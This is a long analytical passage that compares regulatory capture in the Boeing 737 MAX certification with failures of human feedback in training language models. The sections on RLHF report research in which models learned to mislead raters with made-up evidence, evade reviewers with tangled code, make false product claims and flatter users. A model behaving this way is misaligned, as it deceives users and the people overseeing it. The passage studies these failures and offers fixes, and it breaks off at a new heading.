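By this standard, neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things." The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that capture occurred.

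Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *strong* capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced, from *weak* capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. In *corrosive* capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler focused mostly on firms that wanted more regulation to keep out rivals, but a manufacturer seeking approval for a plane usually wants less.

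### A new system on an old plane

The most detailed account of the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of what Boeing knew is based largely on the company's own documents, so it is more reliable than the report's judgments about blame.

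Under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, Boeing updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. The new version, the 737 MAX, had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings can lose lift. When the reading was high in certain conditions, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down even when the angle was normal, and again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

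This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on October 28, 2018, shortly after a mechanic replaced a sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit realized what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the tail surface. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same plane before it crashed with 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff with 157 people on board, again after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS.

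### Avoiding the simulator

Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without new simulator training, which would have burdened airlines. The less a new version differs from the old one, the less extra training its pilots need. Boeing could therefore try to avoid the simulator training by making the MAX fly like its predecessor, as MCAS helped it do, or by making the differences look smaller than they were.

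In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading to check the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. That June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They noted in the minutes that emphasizing it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed.

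The training aim gave Boeing a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, which made people outside the company less likely to question the choice to have the system depend on one sensor. The aim did not by itself require that choice.

### What the FAA did not know

Under the FAA's delegation program, certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the agency's rules. Boeing pays their salaries. Issuers of mortgage securities similarly paid the agencies that rated those securities, but the Boeing employees could also fear for their careers inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

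The table summarizes what the House committee found about the flow of information.

| Year | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew told the agency |
| 2013 | Employees plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, and a representative agrees | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
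| 2015–2016 | A representative questions the reliance on one sensor, and concerns follow about repeated activation | The 2016 concerns do not reach the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a version of MCAS with more power at low speed | Officials approve its removal from the manual hours later, unaware of the change |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivers planes on which a warning about disagreeing sensors does not work | A representative who knows takes no action to inform the agency |

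The simulator result was important because federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the more powerful version with the request to change the manual.

Two other investigations support the main findings. Regulators from several countries, together with experts from the FAA and NASA, wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the reviewers found that the certification documents Boeing gave the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete system. Even if the FAA had read every page, it would have had to work out for itself how the parts fit together.

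The other investigation is a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

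### Too few experts

The Joint Authorities reviewers also found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX (Engineering News, *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*). They thought the FAA's requirements had not kept up with the growing complexity of aircraft (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The agency may simply have been overstretched.

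An invented example suggests why more staff might not have been enough. Suppose a plane has 1,000 features to check, the manufacturer describes 40 of them as new, and the FAA's specialists have time for 100. They check all 40 and pick another 60 at random. They will certainly check a dangerous feature if the manufacturer describes it as new, but if it is described as a small addition to an old one, the chance that they check it is 60 in 960, or about 6%. Doubling the number of specialists raises that chance to only about 17%.

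A shortage of experts therefore makes a misleading description more effective. The FAA's scrutiny of MCAS depended partly on how Boeing described it. Real specialists do not choose what to review at random, though, and a larger team might have noticed how far this "addition" to Speed Trim could move the tail.

### Was it capture?

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture" outright. Carpenter and Moss's first requirement for showing capture is fairly easy to meet. One could say that the FAA should not approve an airliner that a single faulty sensor can bring down before an ordinary crew works out what is wrong. Someone could dispute this by showing that protecting against such failures costs too much for the risk it removes, but that would be difficult because the plane already carried a second sensor.

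The evidence of intent is also unusually good, because Boeing employees wrote down that they wanted to avoid a greater certification burden and how they planned to do it.

The evidence for a shift in policy is weaker. The FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become, so it never decided that such a powerful system could depend on one sensor. This looks more like Volkswagen's deception of emissions regulators than like a judge adopting new standards. The same thing would have happened at an agency with no sympathy for Boeing, as long as it relied on Boeing for information.

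Other decisions fit capture better. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern system that helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings, after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. Boeing hid nothing in this case. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists several times, including over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, many FAA safety employees described their senior leaders as "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". This comes close to describing a shared outlook, but the respondents were subordinates answering after two crashes. Managers are also sometimes right to overrule specialists or consider cost, so a few cases that investigators selected do not establish a consistent pattern.

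After the first crash, the FAA knew much more about MCAS. It issued an emergency directive to airlines but let the MAX keep flying for more than four months. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union, Canada and others had already done so. In the agency's defense, its officials may have believed that a properly warned crew would cope, as a Lion Air crew had the day before the first crash. Regulators who worked less closely with Boeing were quicker to doubt this. But they also had less to lose economically from grounding an American plane, so closeness to Boeing may not fully explain the difference.

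The best explanation of the original approval is therefore that Boeing withheld information from an agency that depended on it. Capture may explain part of the FAA's tolerance of Boeing in other decisions, but the evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that claims of cultural capture generally have this problem, because regulatory decisions nearly always have more than enough causes to explain them. If there was capture, it was probably the weak kind, since flying had become much safer over the previous two decades and nobody seriously proposes that airliners should go without certification.

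### The case for delegation

A regulator may have good reasons to let a company check its own planes. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties between regulators and industry have benefits, because firms usually have information that nobody else has and share it more willingly with a friendly regulator. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, adds that firms produce some of this information only because they hope to influence policy with it. Shutting them out would bring regulation closer to the public's wishes, but the regulator would know less. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an agency that can learn about its field only by monitoring how a firm regulates itself.

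The MAX gives these arguments mixed support. The FAA was on friendly terms with Boeing, yet Boeing did not tell it about the simulator test. But Boeing's representatives did ask some of the right questions. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what caused it to misfire on both flights. An FAA engineer who knew the plane less well might never have thought to ask. Because the warning stayed inside the company, the case for protecting the representatives and requiring them to report concerns to the FAA is stronger than the case for abolishing their role.

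### Repairs since 2019

The FAA appointed an independent team of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, which compares readings from both sensors. The team's work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The Senate Commerce Committee found that, even under worldwide scrutiny, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The committee's investigators also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

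In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in who may act as its representatives, and forbids companies to interfere with them. Two months later the DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 further recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The auditors wrote that it was still not clear that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against representatives, since managers could still affect their pay.

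The month before, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Unlike MCAS, which was a flaw in the design of every MAX, this was a problem with how Boeing had built one plane. In 2019 the FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to approve individual MAX planes, so its own inspectors were responsible for the final approval of this one, but they did not catch the defect. The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting production to 38 MAX planes a month.

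The agency has since relaxed its control. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the FAA raised the limit to 42 planes a month in 2025 and supported Boeing's decision to go to 47 in May 2026. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA approved new MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. The FAA found "comparable" production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and it fully returned this authority to Boeing in July 2026.

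Taking turns was a sensible experiment, because planes from neighboring weeks should be similar. Having both parties inspect the same planes without seeing each other's results would have been more informative, because it would have shown directly whether Boeing's staff passed defects that the FAA's would have caught. Boeing also knew it was being tested, and may be less careful now that the test is over. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

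The experiment provides no evidence about the approval of new designs, where the MCAS failure occurred. The 2020 law was meant to stop the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after the end of 2022. Congress then exempted the unfinished MAX 7 and MAX 10, provided that Boeing made other safety improvements. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, including a computed angle-of-attack reading to check the two physical sensors.

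## Human raters: training for approval makes errors harder to see

Boeing employees described MCAS in a way that would attract less scrutiny from the FAA. Training a language model for human approval can also make its mistakes harder to notice, even if nobody intends it. If raters overlook certain kinds of error, wrong answers with those errors will score better than wrong answers with obvious ones, and training will make the overlooked errors more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people.

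### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an output. The *oracle reward* is whether the output is correct, which may take several experts with unlimited time to establish. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time. The *training reward* is the automatic score that training increases, and it stands in for the human verdict. Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers, so unlike Gao and colleagues, who used a simulated judge, they could compare human verdicts with the truth.

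One task was to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it against two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

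In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder was trained to write programs. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' later verdicts, almost as high as the raters' correlation with one another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and their verdicts (0.49).

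Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about stories. They had three minutes per answer, could consult the story, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9 depending on their accuracy and stated confidence. For each task, raters judged outputs for 250 problems, without knowing which outputs came from before training and which from after. No rater saw the same problem twice.

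| Task and training reward | Change in approval, points | Rater error, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, calculated on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the changes in approval and rater error indicate roughly where the extra approval went. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and error, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers error. For programs, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward,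 error rose by much more than approval, to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. This means that raters also rejected more right answers than before.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some cited invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer, their fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, for example, the trained model supported its wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater gave them as a reason to agree.

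Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five tests. They also became more tangled and contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

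Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The same people judged both sets of outputs. They did not change, but the outputs shifted towards the kind that people judge badly in a few minutes. This is closer to the Volkswagen case than to a judge adopting new standards, although nobody designed the trick. Re-rating old answers would therefore probably not have revealed a problem.

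As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did under the flawed reward. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, therefore made errors persuasive.

### Errors in the next round of labels

Suppose developers collect fresh verdicts on 1,000 answers to train a new reward model, half of the answers are right, and raters accept 60% of the right ones (an invented figure). The false positive rates for the wrong answers come from the task-specific setup, rounded to 41% and 65%.

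| Ratings collected | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 of 500 | 205 of 500 | 41% |
| After training | 300 of 500 | 325 of 500 | 52% |

In the second set of ratings, raters are more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would therefore score wrong answers higher on average, and the next round of training would reinforce them. Collecting ten times as many labels would only measure the same two approval rates more precisely. Random mistakes would do less damage, because if raters misjudged 30% of answers regardless of content, they would still approve 70% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones.

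Real raters may have reached this point. Their error rate in the task-specific setup was 58.5%, and when half the answers are right, an error rate above 50% means that raters accept wrong answers more often than right ones. But Wen and colleagues did not train another model on the new verdicts, so they did not observe the effect of further training.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of repeated training on a model with 410 million parameters. In each round they collected preferences between the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and gains mostly levelled off after three rounds. The most reliable approach was to pool the labels from all rounds and restart from the original model each time.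 When they continued from the latest model, the model could not recover from early overoptimization even with fresh labels.

This supports collecting new ratings when the judge is reliable. The labels came from a fixed 7-billion-parameter model whose preferences counted as the truth, so the labels could not become less accurate as the answers became more persuasive. With human raters, pooling might also help because the early labels would date from when errors were easier to see. Restarting would also discard persuasive habits from earlier rounds, though a reward model trained on mistaken labels could reintroduce them.

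### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story questions. During training, the model saw only a short opening piece of each story, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of these pieces did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the story, so they could not score answers for correctness. Under these conditions, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

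When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues had reported the same pattern. Chandna and colleagues noticed that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

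The shortened stories do not explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept their other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. In Wen and colleagues' control, training on true correctness improved the model's answers, presumably with the same shortened stories, which suggests that their model could have learned more than it did.

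The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check a long text. An appendix to their paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but the paper never discusses the omission or mentions that the stories were shortened. It also describes the setup as standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the story.

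However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three setups. The original measurements of what people accepted therefore still stand for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The programming result is also less vulnerable, because the training reward closely matched how people checked programs. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect, but they did not test this.

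The remaining limitations make it hard to say how large the effect is in practice. Both models were small and are now old. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole story, so a rater with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The payments for judging programs also discouraged caution. A student with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting they were unsure. This makes the confidence ratings unreliable but cannot easily explain the change after training, because the payments stayed the same.

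More capable models could make the problem better or worse. They make fewer mistakes, so more of the answers people approve are right. But the remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard problems, where people have the most trouble checking them.

### Claims that the customer cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that does not depend on a model being unable to find the right answer. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. In a simulated shop, a customer who can see only the prices of several products asks about a particular feature, and an assistant has information about the products.

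One study compared versions of Llama 3 before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a feature, the share of answers claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probability estimates changed less than its claims did, which suggests that it had not simply become confused about the facts.

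In the latter case the truthful answer was available, so the objection about missing stories does not apply. But these figures measure what the model claimed, not how many customers believed it, so they do not replicate the increase in rater error. Such language is also hard to judge. When Liang and colleagues asked people in the same study to identify empty, evasive or misleading statements, the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

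### Preferences that raters do not hold firmly

Everything so far assumes that raters have a stable view of what makes a good answer, even if they sometimes apply it badly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questions this assumption using a technique from psychology. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the wrong photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many explained a choice they had never made, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

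Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to compare pairs of AI answers. Each person made 20 comparisons, and after four of them the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them why. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. The substituted answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

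The 91% figure probably overstates how often people were unaware of the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, and some people's reasons described the answer they had originally chosen. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. More importantly, companies do not normally swap their raters' choices. A rater who picks the better answer and later defends the worse one has still supplied a correct label. The experiment mainly shows that written reasons are poor evidence of why somebody chose an answer, and that many of these choices were weakly held.

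The technique may also change people's preferences. Wu cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a swapped face later tended to choose in line with it, and in which reversing people's answers on a political survey shifted their voting intentions. If the same happened to raters, a faulty rating page could change their preferences as well as the recorded ratings. Wu did not test whether participants judged later answers differently.

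In a separate experiment, Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of an existing data set and training reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on clean test data by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For a small reward model it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one when about 33% were. Errors in close comparisons did much more damage than errors in easy ones. With half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, though the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers. A developer might notice less than Wu did, because real test labels usually come from the same fallible raters as the training labels.

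Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable judgments in PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of AI conversations. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges twice. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person had no real preference about a routine greeting and was just filling in the form.

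They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The reported inconsistency rate is higher, at 36%, but four of the seven pairs of requests differed in meaning, so different ratings may have been justified. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are better evidence. For these, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request at 0.

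In 18.6% of cases, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful, mostly because the remaining raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But consistent raters are not necessarily right. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, and someone with moderate views has more room to vary. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

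Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the type of content. This study and Wu's show that raters' judgments can depend on wording and presentation, which a system trained for approval could learn to exploit. Neither study shows that AI systems had made the raters inconsistent.

### Training raters to fit the algorithm

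Developers can also deliberately change how raters judge. An RLHF algorithm relies on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, and it may learn the wrong preferences if that assumption is wrong. The usual response is to improve the assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit it.

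Participants compared short paths of a vehicle in a simple game, where each move loses one point, a coin earns one point and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another takes three moves directly towards the destination, for a total of −3. A person who counts only the points earned so far should choose the path with the coins, while someone who considers how far each path falls short of the best possible play (its *regret*) should choose the direct one. If an algorithm assumes the wrong rule, its interpretation of either choice will be wrong.

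In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, showing each path's points or regret shifted people's choices towards the corresponding rule. In another, with ten people per group, teaching people a rule beforehand also shifted their choices towards it. When the researchers moved newly trained participants to a different game, those who had learned to count points continued to do so, but training in regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that learning a harder rule and a new game tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question shifted choices for some rules in some settings.

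Following the rule more closely did not always lead to better results. The algorithm learned near-optimal play more often from the choices of people trained in regret. People trained to count points also followed their rule more closely than untrained people did, but the algorithm learned comparatively poor play from their choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues emphasize that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In a game they can check the result, because they taught participants the scoring rules. Raters of chatbot answers have no such rules, so if they agreed with the algorithm more after training, it could be because training helped them express their preferences or because it changed their idea of a good answer. Raters may also adjust their choices unprompted. The researchers cite studies in which people who believed they were training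 a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should follow.

### Helping raters see errors

Raters who still have sound standards but miss errors mainly need more time and better tools. Wen and colleagues list ways other AI models could help, such as breaking a task into parts, writing tests, and criticizing or debating an answer, but they note that few researchers have tried these on misleading errors. In the repaired setup, Chandna and colleagues used labels that show whether each quotation appears in the story. These should expose invented quotations, but not genuine ones taken out of context. For programs, tests with large or unusual inputs would catch errors that people's simple tests miss.

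Wen and colleagues tried to detect the errors with a method that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

Rating tasks need to account for unstable preferences. Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, report their confidence, and make several related comparisons so that contradictions show up. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and varying their order. Measuring drift with repeated items need not take many ratings. If a rater's repeated scores typically differ by about 15 points, roughly 70 repeated ratings would usually be enough to detect an average shift of 5 points.

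These consistency checks would miss a rater who is fooled by the same argument every time. To detect this, developers need experts with enough time to check a random sample of recent outputs, so they can measure the share of wrong outputs that ordinary raters accept. About 400 wrong outputs are enough to estimate this false positive rate to within 5 percentage points. The sample has to come from the current model, because raters may still be good at spotting the mistakes of earlier models.

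## Assistants and feeds: users whose preferences change with use

Developers train chatbots on feedback from paid raters, who judge answers for a few minutes, and from users, who come back day after day. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

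OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added the clicks as a signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

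The update had generally scored well on standard questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the update. After watching the full release for two days, it decided that this had been a mistake. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to block launches over bad behavior even when user trials look good.

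OpenAI could recognize the failure because its written guidelines for the model already discouraged flattery and users had only a few days to get used to it. Slower changes would be harder to catch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if users tire of flattery, but not if they come to like it.

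### How training amplifies agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a narrower definition that they can analyze mathematically, namely how often a model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Ideal RLHF then changes the probability of each answer according to its reward r:

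new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is the strength of optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 while each correction earns 0. Agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach 3% and 7%. Training therefore increases false agreement most where the model was unsure to begin with.

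When optimization is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong optimization favors the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. A developer who compares only the averages may miss this effect. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement, and that this changed behavior in every configuration they tried.

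Their remedy is to penalize agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example above, the penalty would be 1. This requires the developer to know which of the user's beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but difficult for a quarrel with a friend, where there is no known answer to check against.

### Do agreeable assistants change their users?

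Shapira and colleagues treat the raters' preference for agreement as fixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreement affects people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

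In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant that either supported or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the supportive assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the disapproving assistant apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the supportive one. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

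This shows that a short conversation can change how people judge their own behavior. It is weaker evidence that the conversation changed what they wanted from an assistant. The two groups rated different answers, so the higher ratings may mean only that people enjoy hearing that they are right. If both groups had then rated the same new answers, a difference in their ratings would have suggested a change in standards.

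One assistant praised people and the other found fault, so the comparison also combines the effects of support and criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant because readers often took neutral replies for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second pass to strip affirming language from its replies. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

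People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but users of the sycophantic assistant preferred this less strongly than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 on average compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how open they were to being wrong.

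In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the sycophantic assistant than after one with the neutral assistant. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving assistant, although the two teams asked different questions.

The best sign that users changed is the ratings they gave after each conversation. Participants increasingly felt that the sycophantic assistant understood them, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Since the assistant stayed the same, the users must have changed, either in their standards or in how they wrote to it. The neutral assistant's ratings also rose, but more slowly. People may have learned to explain themselves better. Having them rate their first conversation again in the third week would have helped to check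 this.

The lower satisfaction with other people may reflect a change in standards too. Participants who used the neutral assistant rated people 0.56 points higher than the assistant at understanding them. With the sycophantic assistant, this gap was only 0.13 points, and a smaller gap was associated with lower social satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI leads users to expect more from friends and family. If so, there is clearer evidence that the assistant changed how users judge people than that it changed how they judge assistants.

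Much of the preference for flattery exists before prolonged use. When 500 other people briefly tried all three assistants without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Influence that ratings do not reveal

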